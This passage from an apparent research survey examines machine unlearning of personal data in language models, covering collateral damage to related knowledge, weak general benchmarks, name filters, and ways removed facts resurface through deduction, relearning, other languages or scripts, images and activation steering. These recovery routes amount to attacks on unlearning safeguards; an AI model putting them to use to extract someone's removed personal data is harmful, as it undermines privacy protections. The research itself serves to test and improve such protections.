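| RWKU | 64.0 | 65.1 | 41.4 | 40.5 |
| Opt-Out's procedure | 36.9 | 45.3 | 39.8 | 15.3 |
| MAGE | 33.0 | 40.4 | 41.2 | 16.6 |

Every row used the same objective, but the results ranged from no forgetting to the loss of half the target score. Larger drops in the target score generally came with larger drops in the neighbours' score. No forget set produced strong forgetting with little damage to neighbours, which suggests that it is hard to remove one famous person from a model without damaging knowledge of others.

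A model may also learn to recognise the kind of question it should not answer. Bushipaka and colleagues describe an earlier test that combined a question from the forget set and one from the retain set in the same prompt. The unlearned model tended either to refuse both or to answer both correctly. If it had lost only the facts behind the first question, the second question should not have affected its answer to the first.

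### Which other knowledge suffers most

The obvious places to look for damage are the model's knowledge of people connected with the target and of people in the same profession. *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?* (Chang and Lee, 2025) added a less obvious one, questions worded like the forgotten ones. For example, a model that has unlearned the answer to "When was J. K. Rowling born?" might also fail to answer "When was Nelson Mandela born?"

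They masked names and dates in the questions and counted how many character changes would turn one question into another. Two questions counted as similar if they matched by at least 75 per cent. Chang and Lee then removed ten prominent people from Llama 3 8B, without a retain set, and tuned each method to forget by roughly the same amount. They also removed invented authors from a model trained on TOFU, where neither kind of neighbour has a link to the target. The table shows how much of its original score each group of neighbours lost, in per cent:

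| Method | Real: linked people | Real: same profession | Real: similar wording | TOFU: same profession | TOFU: similar wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42 | 43 | 51 | 42 | 35 |
| NPO | 43 | 43 | 52 | 61 | 61 |
| "I don't know" training | 72 | 74 | 77 | 71 | 64 |
| DPO | 76 | 70 | 82 | 55 | 42 |

For real people, performance fell most on similarly worded questions with every method. Except under DPO, results differed little between people connected to the target and people who only shared the target's profession. Chang and Lee say that similar wording also did worst in TOFU, but their figures show the opposite for three methods and a tie for NPO. The TOFU comparison uses only 34 questions in each group, so it is weak evidence either way.

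Even the result for real people may not be due to wording. Two questions that read "When was X born?" also ask for the same type of fact, so the experiment mixes the two explanations. Chang and Lee partly separated them by rewording the neighbour questions while keeping the type of fact. The similar group still lost between 2 and 9 percentage points more than the dissimilar one, which suggests that the type of fact matters too. If so, removing Velde would put the model's knowledge of other people's birthplaces and employers at greater risk than its knowledge of, say, what her colleagues studied.

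The damage extended beyond people. After "I don't know" training, scores on similarly worded questions fell by 77 per cent for people and by 86 to 91 per cent for companies, products, creative works and fictional characters. The paper reports a similar gap for gradient ascent and NPO, but its figures for the two methods are identical in all four non-human categories, which looks like a copying error.

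These gaps between groups are small compared with what every group lost. Results from a method that destroys at least 40 per cent of the score for all neighbours are weak evidence of how finely the model separates them. Adding a retain set gave a more useful result. With gradient difference, the score on similarly worded questions fell from 0.77 to 0.54 when the retain set contained other such questions, but to 0.24 when it contained people in the same profession. With NPO, the choice of retain set made little difference, and the same-profession set did slightly better.

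*Rethinking Benign Relearning* reports that rewording the forget questions in many different sentence structures before unlearning speeds up forgetting and reduces the damage to the model's other abilities. Some of that damage may therefore come from training on a narrow set of sentence patterns.

Bushipaka and colleagues tested the choice of retain set on 20 lesser-known people, including Varchi. Direct neighbours are things connected to the person, such as Florence, and indirect neighbours are people with similar professions. Protecting indirect neighbours preserved more of the model's other knowledge with all three methods they tried, while protecting direct neighbours led to better forgetting with two of them, gradient difference and NPO. The indirect set was about three times as large, which may explain part of its advantage. The paper recommends mixing the two, although its own balanced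 set did not improve forgetting or preservation over the best single set. The clearest improvement came from changing the training schedule to pair each person's forget questions with that person's own neighbours, which made results vary less from person to person.

### Damage by distance

Sorting neighbours into groups hides how far the damage extends. Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, treat distance as continuous. For a topic c that the model should forget, they define the ripple effect at distance x as

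R(x) = mean of (accuracy before − accuracy after), over topics at distance x from c

This gives a curve instead of a single score. The main test covers biology topics related to weapons, not people. It uses 584 topics from a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, with up to 1,000 related Wikipedia articles for each. A language model wrote five multiple-choice questions per article, about 353,000 in all. The distance between two articles depends on how similar their texts are, which doesn't always reflect how related their meanings are. For example, the close neighbours of Agent Orange include an album of that name and the blood orange.

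Rinberg and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B. Accuracy fell most near the target and generally recovered with distance. The recovery was smooth with ELM, but TAR and gradient difference caused steep losses at every distance. All eight methods reduced accuracy somewhat even on remote topics.

The targets' immediate neighbours, including those that covered the same subject in other words, also lost much less than the exact questions in the original benchmark. Ma and colleagues found something similar with invented authors. In both cases, unlearning failed to remove the target completely and also damaged other knowledge.

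When the researchers repeated the test on three other model families, each method produced nearly identical curves across the models. They conclude that the ripple effect depends more on the method than on the model. This supports the view that crude methods cause much of the damage, though the models may also behave alike because they learned from similar text. It is still uncertain whether removing knowledge about a person would produce the same curves as removing a biology topic.

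The damage also seems to depend on distance inside the model. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) measured how close retained examples were to the forget set in the model's representations, and the closest were damaged most by unlearning. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, November 2026) reported that removing some entities can damage others with overlapping representations, even when they have no obvious connection. A list of someone's relatives, colleagues and fellow professionals could therefore miss some of the people a removal affects.

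Most of the evidence suggests that it is hard to remove one person from a model without damaging what it knows about others. The best result comes from TOFU, where NPO with a complete forget set removed an invented author and barely affected real ones. But the model had only recently learned about that author, from 20 questions. Models know famous people from many texts, and methods that made them forget much about a famous person also removed much of what they knew about people connected to that person.

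### What general scores miss

The multiple-choice test MMLU is the usual check on whether unlearning has harmed a model. In the RWKU experiment with MAGE's questions, the MMLU score fell by about one point, from 42.4 to 41.2, while the neighbours' score fell by almost 29 points. Anyone who looked only at MMLU would have concluded that the removal did little damage to other knowledge.

In one experiment by Bushipaka and colleagues, which used gradient difference and protected only direct neighbours, the score for surrounding knowledge was below 0.20 for 10 of the 20 people, compared with a starting average of 0.73, while the MMLU score rose by about 1.3 per cent.

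General benchmarks can also miss the damage from unlearning hazardous topics. Earlier reports on the eight methods in *RippleBench* found minimal losses on MMLU. *RA²*, another unlearning method, uses a set of reference points to protect knowledge near a forbidden topic. *RA²* (2026) reports that cutting these points from 5,000 to 512 lowered a score for knowledge near the topic from 41.8 to 37.0 but hardly changed the MMLU score. *PreUnlearn* (2026) cites earlier evidence that TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, can miss collateral damage.

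Such damage does not show up in MMLU scores, partly because few of the questions concern any particular neighbourhood. The format may also help the model, which only has to recognise the right answer among four. In the experiment with MAGE's questions, the score on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer, fell from 40.6 to 16.6, a larger proportional loss than on the target. The damage had therefore reached general factual knowledge without showing up in MMLU.

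MMLU scores sometimes fall, as they did by five points with Opt-Out. A fall is good evidence of broad damage, but a stable score is weak evidence that the model has kept its knowledge of the world. The effect on that knowledge depends heavily on the case. Removing an invented author from a complete list left TOFU's world facts almost untouched, while removing celebrities cut the model's TriviaQA score by more than half. The celebrity runs used NPO without a retain set, so better methods might do much less harm.

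### Blocking a name instead

A company that runs a chatbot can avoid all this damage by blocking the output instead of editing the weights. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error when it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI over false claims about him. Another was David Mayer, a name shared by many people, which OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged by mistake.

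Blocking is a crude way to handle an error about one fact. In April 2024 the privacy group NOYB complained to Austria's data protection authority after ChatGPT gave the wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to NOYB, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date. OpenAI said it could block answers to prompts containing his name, but it could not block the date alone without suppressing everything else about him.

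NOYB's later complaint, about the Norwegian man in the false murder story, raises the opposite problem. By the time NOYB filed it, ChatGPT searched the web when asked about people and no longer told the story, but NOYB argued that the false information might still be in the model. Neither complaint has produced a ruling that stands.

Choi and colleagues tested a softer form of blocking, in which the prompt tells the model to refuse any question about a named target. On Llama 3.1 8B, this raised forget quality from 45.5 to 64.8 and lowered the MMLU score by less than a point, a far smaller drop than with any method that changed the weights. On the smaller Phi-3.5 Mini, it hardly improved forgetting and lowered retain quality from 34.9 to 26.4.

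A filter that looks for a person's name can also miss text about her that doesn't use it. If someone asks who designed a particular crane in Rotterdam, a filter on the prompt would let the question through because it doesn't mention Velde. A filter on the answer could catch her name, but it would miss a reply that gives her birthplace and employer without naming her. The answer filter would also block answers that name any other Nora Velde. And since the weights haven't changed, anyone who obtains the model without the filter can still ask about her.

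## What remains after a person has been removed

Unlearning, unlike a name filter, changes the model's weights, but a model that stops answering questions about Nora Velde may still contain the removed facts. Someone might recover them by deducing them from its answers about other people, training it a little further, or asking in another language.

### Facts that other people's records imply

Suppose Velde asks a developer to remove the identity of her mother, Ilse. The unlearning works, and the model no longer names Ilse when someone asks about Velde's mother. But the model still knows that Ilse is the mother of Pieter, and that Pieter and Nora are full siblings. Since full siblings have the same mother, the deleted fact follows:

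(Pieter, mother, Ilse) and (Nora, full sibling, Pieter) → (Nora, mother, Ilse)

Anyone can still work out the deleted fact by asking two more questions. To prevent this, the developer must also remove at least one of the other two facts. Even that may not be enough, because the model may also contain the fact that Ilse's child is Pieter, which implies that Pieter's mother is Ilse. One deletion therefore leads to more, some of them in the records of people who never requested one.

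Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, use the term deep unlearning for removal that rules out such deductions. Let K be the facts a model knows, U the facts that a method removes and R a set of rules. A target fact k is deeply unlearned if

k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R)

where K \ U is what remains, and Ω adds everything that follows from it under the rules.

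There are often several ways to achieve this. A minimal set is a group of facts whose removal blocks every deduction of the target, with no fact in it that the model could have kept. If the model knew only the three facts about Ilse's family, there would be two minimal sets, each containing the target and one of the other facts. Wu and colleagues score a method on two measures:

- Recall is the share of a minimal set that the method removed, using whichever minimal set gives the highest share. A method that removed only the target in Ilse's family would score 1/2.
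- Accuracy is the share of facts outside that set that the model still knows.

Researchers built a dataset, EDU-RELAT, that describes 100 fictitious people from four generations. It has 400 family relations, 300 biographical facts (birth years, birthplaces and jobs) and 48 rules about families. They fine-tuned four models on these facts, then tried to remove 55 family relations, one at a time. Removing a single relation so that it could not be deduced from the remaining facts and rules could require removing more than ten facts.

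Gradient ascent could remove the target alone without much damage, but none of the four methods reached 0.8 on both recall and accuracy. The best accuracy at a recall of at least 0.8 was 0.77, for gradient ascent on Llama 2 7B. In a dataset of 700 facts, the model therefore lost about 160 it should have kept, in order to remove one family relation. The best accuracies at that recall for the two smallest models were 0.66 and 0.62. Accuracy fell most for other family relations. With gradient ascent on the two Llama models, it was only about 0.6 for these relations but stayed above 0.8 for biographical facts.

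None of these methods used a retain set, so they may have removed more of the model's other knowledge than necessary. However, a recall of 0.8 is a lenient standard, because the target may still follow from the part of the minimal set that remains. Two of the rules are also wrong as printed in the paper, since they would make a person's son-in-law or daughter-in-law that person's child, though this may only be a misprint.

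It is debatable whether a developer should aim for deep unlearning. A model retrained without Velde's own records could still learn from Pieter's that Ilse is his mother and Nora his sister. The usual standard compares an unlearned model with a retrained one, so by that standard it is correct to leave those facts in place. Deep unlearning would remove some of them, even though they are also facts about Pieter. That makes sense if the aim is to keep a fact secret, but it makes less sense if the aim is only to undo the effect of someone's data.

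### Facts that stay in the weights

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a strict definition of removal. Imagine two worlds that differ only in whether Velde was born in 1984 or 1985. Developers in each world train a model and then make it unlearn her birth year. If the unlearning really removed the information, nobody could tell from the weights which world a model came from. In symbols,

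I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the true answer, θ the weights before unlearning and U(θ) the weights after it. I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with a relearning test. They choose facts that are independent, meaning that someone who knows some of them can't guess the rest. After a model has unlearned all of them, they retrain it on four fifths and test it on the remaining fifth. If it does well on facts it did not see again, the information must still have been in its weights. The result is a recovery rate:

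recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy of the original model after the same retraining)

The experiments tested three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B: gradient difference, training on wrong answers, and RMU, which scrambles a model's internal activations when it processes text on the unwanted subject. They used three sets of facts the model had learned in its original training, including the years of major twentieth-century events. The recovery rate after retraining was at least 88 per cent for every method when unlearning did little harm to other knowledge. Stronger unlearning did more harm, but retraining still often brought the facts back.

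A recovery rate of 88 per cent overstates how much knowledge survived, because a model can guess some answers correctly. The questions had four possible answers, so guessing would be right about 25 per cent of the time. If the original model scored 70 per cent, for example, a model that had lost all the knowledge would still have a recovery rate of about 36 per cent. But 88 per cent is far above what guessing alone could explain.

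The results differed for invented people with random birth years, whom the model had learned about through fine-tuning. RMU's recovery rate was still high, but the other two methods' rates were below 35 per cent. A model that had never learned these birth years scored up to 31.2 per cent after the same retraining, so these two methods may have erased nearly everything. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. If so, EDU-RELAT, like TOFU, may make facts about real people look easier to erase than they are.

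They also checked that the test can detect hidden knowledge about individuals. They taught a model people's birth years by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of those years and keep the rest by changing only the second half. The unlearned facts must therefore still have been in the first half. Accuracy on them was 35 per cent before the test and 83 per cent after it.

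A low recovery rate is weaker evidence than a high one, because if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, relearning some facts might not uncover the others. The test also requires independent facts, which rules out much of a biography. Velde's employer, for example, is a good clue to the city where she works.

Later research found that even knowledge from fine-tuning can survive unlearning. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, trained models to answer "I don't know" to questions about invented authors from TOFU. Shifting the models' internal vectors in a single direction, without retraining, then recovered about 50 per cent of the unlearned knowledge in Qwen2.5-7B and 90 per cent in Gemma 2 9B. The contrast with Deeb and Roger's result for birth years may be due to the unlearning method, since a model can learn to refuse without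 losing the answer.

### Unlearning when the location is known

Relearning tests show that knowledge has survived, but not whether the unlearning method changed the wrong weights. *LACUNA* can test this because it controlled where the models stored the knowledge. It divided 1,200 synthetic people, with details such as email addresses and phone numbers, into six groups. Each group was assigned its own random 5 per cent of most of the weights in two models, one with about 1 billion weights and one with 7 billion. Training on text about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group, while training on ordinary text could change all of them. The models kept their general abilities. When each group had only 1 or 2 per cent of the weights, the models could not memorise enough personal data.

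For each of four types of data, the researchers selected 200 people whose details the model had memorised. They tried to make it forget half of them, who came from three of the groups, and keep the other half, who came from the other three. They then measured how well each method had targeted the right weights:

precision = P(s_in > s_out)

Here, s measures how strongly unlearning changed a weight, s_in is the value of s for a random weight assigned to the groups to be forgotten, and s_out is the value for a random weight outside those groups. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The researchers calculated s in several ways and reported the best result for each method.

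The study tested AlphaEdit, SimNPO (a variant of NPO) and MemFlex, which uses gradients to choose which parts of the model to change. It compared them with OracleGrad, which applies gradient difference only to the weights known to hold the data. The table shows the results for email addresses in the smaller model. Recall here is the percentage of tokens in the correct answers that the model still predicted.

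| Method | Recall, people to forget | Recall, people to keep | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2 | 58.8 | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8 | 98.0 | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7 | 100.0 | 0.515 |
| OracleGrad | 1.6 | 100.0 | 0.915 |

SimNPO was the best of the ordinary methods at targeting the right weights, but it did barely better than chance. It still suppressed most of the email addresses and kept the other group's data. A method can therefore do well when tested with questions while mostly changing weights that do not hold the facts.

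AlphaEdit damaged the data it should have kept more than the data it should have removed. When the researchers used stronger settings, recall fell almost equally for both groups. They think AlphaEdit can't separate the two when the questions have the same format, because the model's activations overlap too much. MemFlex performed worse than the table suggests. It preserved 98 per cent of the tokens for the data it should have kept, but the average probability of the correct answers fell to 1.7 per cent.

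Each method's precision was about the same in the larger model as in the smaller one, at 0.512 for SimNPO and 0.911 for OracleGrad. But SimNPO lowered the larger model's MMLU score by 25 to 31 points, depending on the type of data, while OracleGrad lowered it by at most 1.5.

The researchers also retrained the unlearned models on other people's data and counted how many of the 100 forgotten people's email addresses the models then leaked. Models unlearned with AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked many, those with SimNPO leaked fewer, and those with OracleGrad leaked the fewest. For phone numbers and driver's licence numbers, SimNPO prevented leaks as well as OracleGrad did. The larger model generally leaked much less, but this may only mean that the test was too weak for it.

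These results suggest that knowing the location helps, which supports *Mechanistic Unlearning* over Lee and colleagues. But OracleGrad had a different objective from the other methods as well as the correct location, and *LACUNA* does not compare it with gradient difference applied to all the weights, so the results do not isolate the effect of location. SimNPO's results for phone and licence numbers also show that a method can withstand this test while targeting the wrong weights.

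The experiment also made the problem easier in two ways. The people to forget and the people to keep had separate weights by design, which may not be true of an ordinary model. And each group's weights held the data of 200 people, so OracleGrad never had to remove one person while keeping others stored in the same weights.

The choice of data also made removal easier. In early trials, some methods removed little when the people to forget and the people to keep had the same type of data. The researchers therefore used different types in all the reported experiments, such as email addresses for the first group and something else for the second. A real request would usually be harder, because a developer who removes Velde's email address would want to keep everyone else's.

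### Asking in another language

*FAME* shows how far unlearning falls short of retraining when the language stays the same. It covers five languages, but each of its fictional actors appears in only one of them, and Savelli and colleagues pool the results, so it can't show whether a fact removed in one language survives in another.

They scored Llama 3.2 3B's answers by how much their wording overlapped with the correct ones. For actors the model should have forgotten, the score was 49.2 before unlearning. A model retrained without those actors still scored 29.2, because even wrong answers share some words with the correct ones. Training the model to refuse came closest to retraining, at 32.4, while the other methods scored between 40.4 and 49.7. When the model had to forget only some facts about each actor, no method scored below 39.2, compared with 29.6 for the retrained model. Refusal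 training was the only method that scored higher, and so worse, on this task than on forgetting whole actors.

Refusals can also reveal that someone has been removed. In the same experiment, an attack designed to detect whether a model was trained on an actor's data scored 0.868 after refusal training, compared with 0.507 for the retrained model. When asked for the address of one of the removed actors, a smaller retrained model generated a made-up address, while the model trained to refuse responded that it had no information.

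Xiang and colleagues tested whether facts survive in a second language. They taught Qwen2.5-7B about the fictional authors in TOFU in one language, made it unlearn some of them in the same or another language, and then asked about those authors. For facts learned in English, the model scored 93 out of 100 on English questions before unlearning. Unlearning in English lowered that score by 90 points, but unlearning in Chinese, German, Russian or Turkish lowered it by only 7 to 17. Unlearning in English had more effect on facts learned in other languages. It lowered the score on German questions by 41 points for facts learned in German, and the score on Turkish questions by 55 points for facts learned in Turkish.

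The reason may be where unlearning acts. Xiang and colleagues found that it left the early layers, where different languages share similar representations, largely intact, and mostly changed the later layers, which turn those representations into words of a particular language. Unlearning may therefore block the last step towards an answer in one language while leaving the fact in place.

Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, extended the test to 174 combinations of language and script. They measured how much access to a fact remained with

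R = (p_after − p_never) / (p_before − p_never)

where p_before and p_after are the probabilities of the right answer before and after unlearning, and p_never is its probability in a model that never learned the fact. Removal is 1 − R, so 100 per cent matches a model that never learned the fact, and anything higher means that the method has suppressed the answer too much. All the models learned and unlearned the facts in the same language. The table shows percentages, averaged over many models:

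| Method | Removed, same language | Removed, other languages | Other languages with at least 90% removed | Access left in the worst language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 97.2 | 81.8 | 30.0 | 49.2 |
| Gradient difference | 99.7 | 110.5 | 71.1 | 26.2 |
| RMU | 100.2 | 63.5 | 18.0 | 75.4 |

Removal by gradient difference appears complete on average, but in some languages over a quarter of the access remained. That access was small to begin with, though. Learning the facts raised the probability of the right answer by 0.82 on average in the original language, but by only 0.09 when both question and answer were in another language. Even in the worst language, a large remaining share may therefore correspond to a low probability of revealing the fact.

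A change of script can matter as much as a change of language. In one example, a model unlearned an invented author's genre using Hindi questions written in Latin letters. The probability of the right answer fell from 0.538 to less than 0.001 when the question was in Latin letters, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 when the same question was in ordinary Hindi script.

Dehghanpour Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Amnesia*, trained a model on facts about the TOFU authors in ten languages. Unlearning in one language mostly affected only that language, with some transfer between similar languages, and the pattern was much the same for all three methods they tested. This setup may be closer to the case of a famous person, who appears in a model's training data in many languages. The model may have stored the same fact several times, as it seems to do with a fact and its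 reverse, so that removing one copy leaves the others.

Skow and colleagues found that unlearning the facts in every language did more damage to other facts and to the model's writing in other languages. They propose unlearning them in only a few languages, the ones the model represents most similarly to the rest. Compared with choosing languages uniformly, this reduced the average remaining access to the facts in the other languages by 7.8 to 27.3 per cent, but much of that access remained.

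### Showing a picture

Many models now accept images, so someone can ask about a person without using a name. *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces UNLINK-VL, a benchmark that tests whether removed knowledge still appears when a question uses a picture instead of a name. It covers 250 real entities, including people, landmarks, countries and films, that the tested models could recognise from both a name and a picture. Each fact has one question that names the entity and another that shows it.

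The researchers removed the facts using either text alone or text with pictures. The table gives the percentage of questions that Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly after NPO, the method that removed the most:

| Unlearning | Asked by name | Asked with a picture |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 | 82.6 |
| With text alone | 49.8 | 71.0 |
| With pictures | 62.9 | 45.2 |

After unlearning with text alone, the model lost about 41 per cent of its correct answers to questions with a name, but only 14 per cent of those to questions with a picture. Unlearning with pictures carried over better to the other type of question, though still incompletely. Across the four methods, each run in two versions, the effect was on average 21.2 percentage points smaller on the other type of question after unlearning with text, and 12.2 points smaller after unlearning with pictures.

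In one example, the model was trained on text to unlearn Taylor Swift's birthplace. It then answered that it did not know when asked about her by name, but correctly answered "West Reading" when shown her picture. A picture gives the model a route to the same facts that does not pass through the tokens of her name, and unlearning with text may have had little effect on that route.

Even without a change of format, the model answered about half the questions by name after the removal, and 55.6 per cent when Liu and colleagues reworded them. Its accuracy on related entities that it should have remembered fell from 82.3 to 67.4 per cent. The published averages combine people with other kinds of entity, so removal may work better or worse for people alone.

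### Removing one person's data can expose another's

Retraining without someone's data avoids all these problems except deduction. But it can create a new risk for other people, as Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues found in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on Wikipedia text with real email addresses inserted, each appearing once. They then prompted the model 25,000 times and recorded every address it produced that was in the training data.

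Next, they removed those addresses from the data, fine-tuned the original model again and repeated the same prompts. The removed addresses no longer appeared, but the model produced others it had not produced before. They kept removing the addresses that appeared, and after four rounds the prompts produced no more. Removing a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones.

Retraining a model normally causes some variation, so the researchers also retrained five models without removing anything. In every comparison, the models with data removed revealed more new addresses than these five did, so chance alone doesn't explain the effect. The owners of the newly exposed addresses had seemed safe only because the test hadn't yet produced those addresses. The first model could already predict them relatively easily, which suggests that it had been close to memorising them.

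Adding data can have a similar effect. The researchers trained ten models on increasing amounts of the same data and checked how many of the earlier addresses each one revealed. In 41 of 45 comparisons, the model trained on more data revealed more addresses, and in one case the number rose about 7.5-fold.

An address can become extractable after training has moved on to other text. The cause is often overlapping text, such as a first name that two people share. The researchers identified 177 addresses that had appeared this way. When they removed text containing the same names from the later training data and repeated that stage, only ten of those addresses became extractable. So a developer who tests a model once and doesn't find Velde's address can't be sure it will stay hidden after further training on other people's data.

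These experiments concern exact strings of characters, which a model may store differently from facts such as Velde's employer. They also used retraining, so it isn't known whether approximate unlearning would expose other people's data in the same way. But they do show that retraining a model without one person's data, the standard for judging unlearning, can make it reveal more about someone else.

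## Training models without knowledge of particular people

A developer could try to train a model without teaching it about Nora Velde, to avoid having to unlearn facts about her later. The three main ways to do this are to filter the training text, to confine the unwanted knowledge to weights that can later be deleted, and to keep facts about people in a database outside the model.

### Filtering the training text

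The simplest filter would discard every document that names a person. This would remove biographies, most history and news, and much of science, where discoveries are credited to people and laws and theorems are named after them. An article about the port of Rotterdam might mention Velde once, as the designer of a crane, and the filter would discard the port's history and trade figures too. A filter for Velde alone would remove almost no training data, but the developer would have to know before training that she would object.

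The measurements of how much data a filter discards come from subjects other than people. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a filter for hazardous biology that catches 98 per cent of its target and discards over 8 per cent of the training data. Only 44 per cent of the discarded text is hazardous. People appear in far more documents than hazardous biology does, so a filter for them would presumably discard much more.

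*Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering*, by researchers from Anthropic and Stanford, reports that filtering out individual tokens removed medical knowledge more efficiently than filtering out whole documents, while preserving knowledge of related fields. The equivalent for people would be to remove the name from the sentence about the crane and keep the rest.

In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) used a name-finding program to replace each name in the training text with a placeholder such as PERSON184, which stayed the same throughout a document. They then trained pairs of models with up to 3 billion weights, one on the original text and one on the masked text. When someone asks a masked model a question, software masks the names in the question in the same way and puts the real names back into the answer.

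Without supporting text, the masked models answered factual questions at close to chance level. This is weaker evidence that they lacked factual knowledge than it seems, because a question about where PERSON1 was born is unanswerable whatever a model has learned. Their ability to use information from an accompanying text is more informative. When the text contained the answer, a masked model with 1.7 billion weights got 30.6 per cent of the questions in one test right, compared with 25.9 per cent for an otherwise identical unmasked model. In a fact-checking test, the masked model scored 95.1 and the unmasked model 86.0. Some of the advantage may come from the placeholders themselves, since a label like PERSON shows which words could answer a question that begins with "who". Other ways of corrupting the training text, such as shuffling the names, helped only marginally.

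The masks also covered places, organisations and events. A model trained this way can't learn where Velde works or that Rotterdam is in the Netherlands, so the main results do not show how much masking only people would harm performance.

Masking also misses some identifying information. The program missed 10 to 13 per cent of names, and a description can identify someone without a name. Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues expect the missed names to be mostly rare ones and therefore to matter little for factual knowledge overall. But missing rare names is a problem for privacy, because a private person like Velde is more likely to have one than a president is. Whether a missed detail can later be extracted from a model depends partly on chance. Borkar and colleagues took four email addresses that had become extractable from a model some time after it was trained on them, and repeated the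 intervening training with different text. On average, the addresses became extractable again in about 36 per cent of the trials.

A developer can't get the same result by masking names only in an ordinary model's prompts, evidently because models trained on text with names rely on them. In *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026), masking names in the input lowered scores on RGB, a test of answering questions from retrieved documents, by 0.22 to 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1. The strongest of the five models lost the most on average across all the tests.

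### Confining knowledge to chosen weights

The second approach lets the model read everything but controls which weights learn from which text.

Ordinary training repeats two passes. In the forward pass, the model reads some text and predicts each next token, and the loss measures how wrong the predictions were. In the backward pass, the training program works back from the loss through the layers to calculate a gradient for every weight. It then uses these gradients to adjust the weights.

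Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, left the forward pass alone and put barriers into the backward pass. If v is some value inside the network and g(v) the gradient that reaches it, then

g(v) = Σ α(v, u) × g(u) × ∂u/∂v

where the sum covers every later value u that v feeds into directly. With every α equal to 1, this is ordinary training. An α of 0 blocks the path from u back to v, so nothing behind the barrier learns through it. The developer chooses the α values separately for each piece of text and can thereby steer what the model learns from some tokens into a chosen region, then delete that region after training.

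In one test, they trained a model with 0.7 billion weights and routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons at first raised the loss slightly more on general text than on text about hazardous biology. They then briefly retrained the model on general text and tried to restore the biology with two examples. Afterward, the loss was still 0.182 above its original level on biology, compared with 0.032 on general text. The gap was almost as large when they excluded the 20 routed words from the calculation, so the deleted neurons had stored more of the subject than those words.

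Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. Once a region contains features useful for a subject, the model uses them for related text too, and is less likely to learn the same thing elsewhere. Absorption means that a developer doesn't have to label every relevant sentence, but it could also make it harder to separate one person from another. When the researchers routed only the word "California" to a single component of the model's vectors, the words most closely aligned with that component afterwards included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento". A region reserved for Velde might likewise absorb part of what the model learns about her colleagues.

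Selective Gradient Masking, which Shilov and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a stricter version. It reserves some attention heads and neurons in every layer for the unwanted subject, here biology, and treats three kinds of text differently:

| Text | Forward pass | Backward pass | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All weights take part | Gradients for unreserved weights set to zero | Reserved only |
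| Labelled as something else | Reserved weights set to zero | Ordinary | Unreserved only |
| Unlabelled | All weights take part | Ordinary | Both |

The first row keeps biology out of the general weights. The second trains those weights to work without the reserved ones, so that deleting the reserved ones later does little harm. The third allows absorption. After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero.

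Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia, in which biology articles made up 3.7 per cent of the text. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer for biology. At any given level of general performance, the model had less knowledge of biology than models trained on filtered text, even when the filter also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. This is probably because articles on other subjects also contain biology. Facts about a person are similarly scattered across articles, so the result is encouraging for training models without them. However, the model learned everything else more slowly, which was equivalent to wasting about 5 per cent of the computing power.

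The removal was also hard to reverse. The model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to relearn the subject, as many as the strictly filtered model. A model that had learned biology normally and then unlearned it with RMU needed 13 million.

A successor called GRAM works at larger scales. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) added a small removable module to every layer for each of four subjects, including virology and cybersecurity. Deleting a module had nearly the same effect as never training on that subject. A simpler version covering only virology performed about as well as filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion weights. When half the training text had no labels, GRAM removed knowledge better than filtering did.

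All these experiments removed topics. *LACUNA* instead confined data about synthetic people to particular weights, but each group of 200 people took up 5 per cent of most of the weights, so only about twenty groups would fit without overlapping. Using one region for everyone would be more practical, but deleting it would remove knowledge of Napoleon along with knowledge of Velde. Someone who complains only after training would also have no region of her own to delete.

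### Does entanglement cause the damage?

Reserved weights also help researchers study whether unlearning damages other knowledge because the methods are crude or because the knowledge is entangled, which can't be settled with ordinary models alone. Researchers can keep the method fixed and vary how entangled the model's knowledge is.

In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six models of 254 million weights each on Wikipedia. They used Selective Gradient Masking for the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent of the training steps and ordinary training before that. They kept the weights reserved for biology because they wanted models in which biology was separate but still present. More masking produced more separation on three measures of the distance between the models' vectors for biology and for unrelated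 text, with the largest increase between 40 and 60 per cent.

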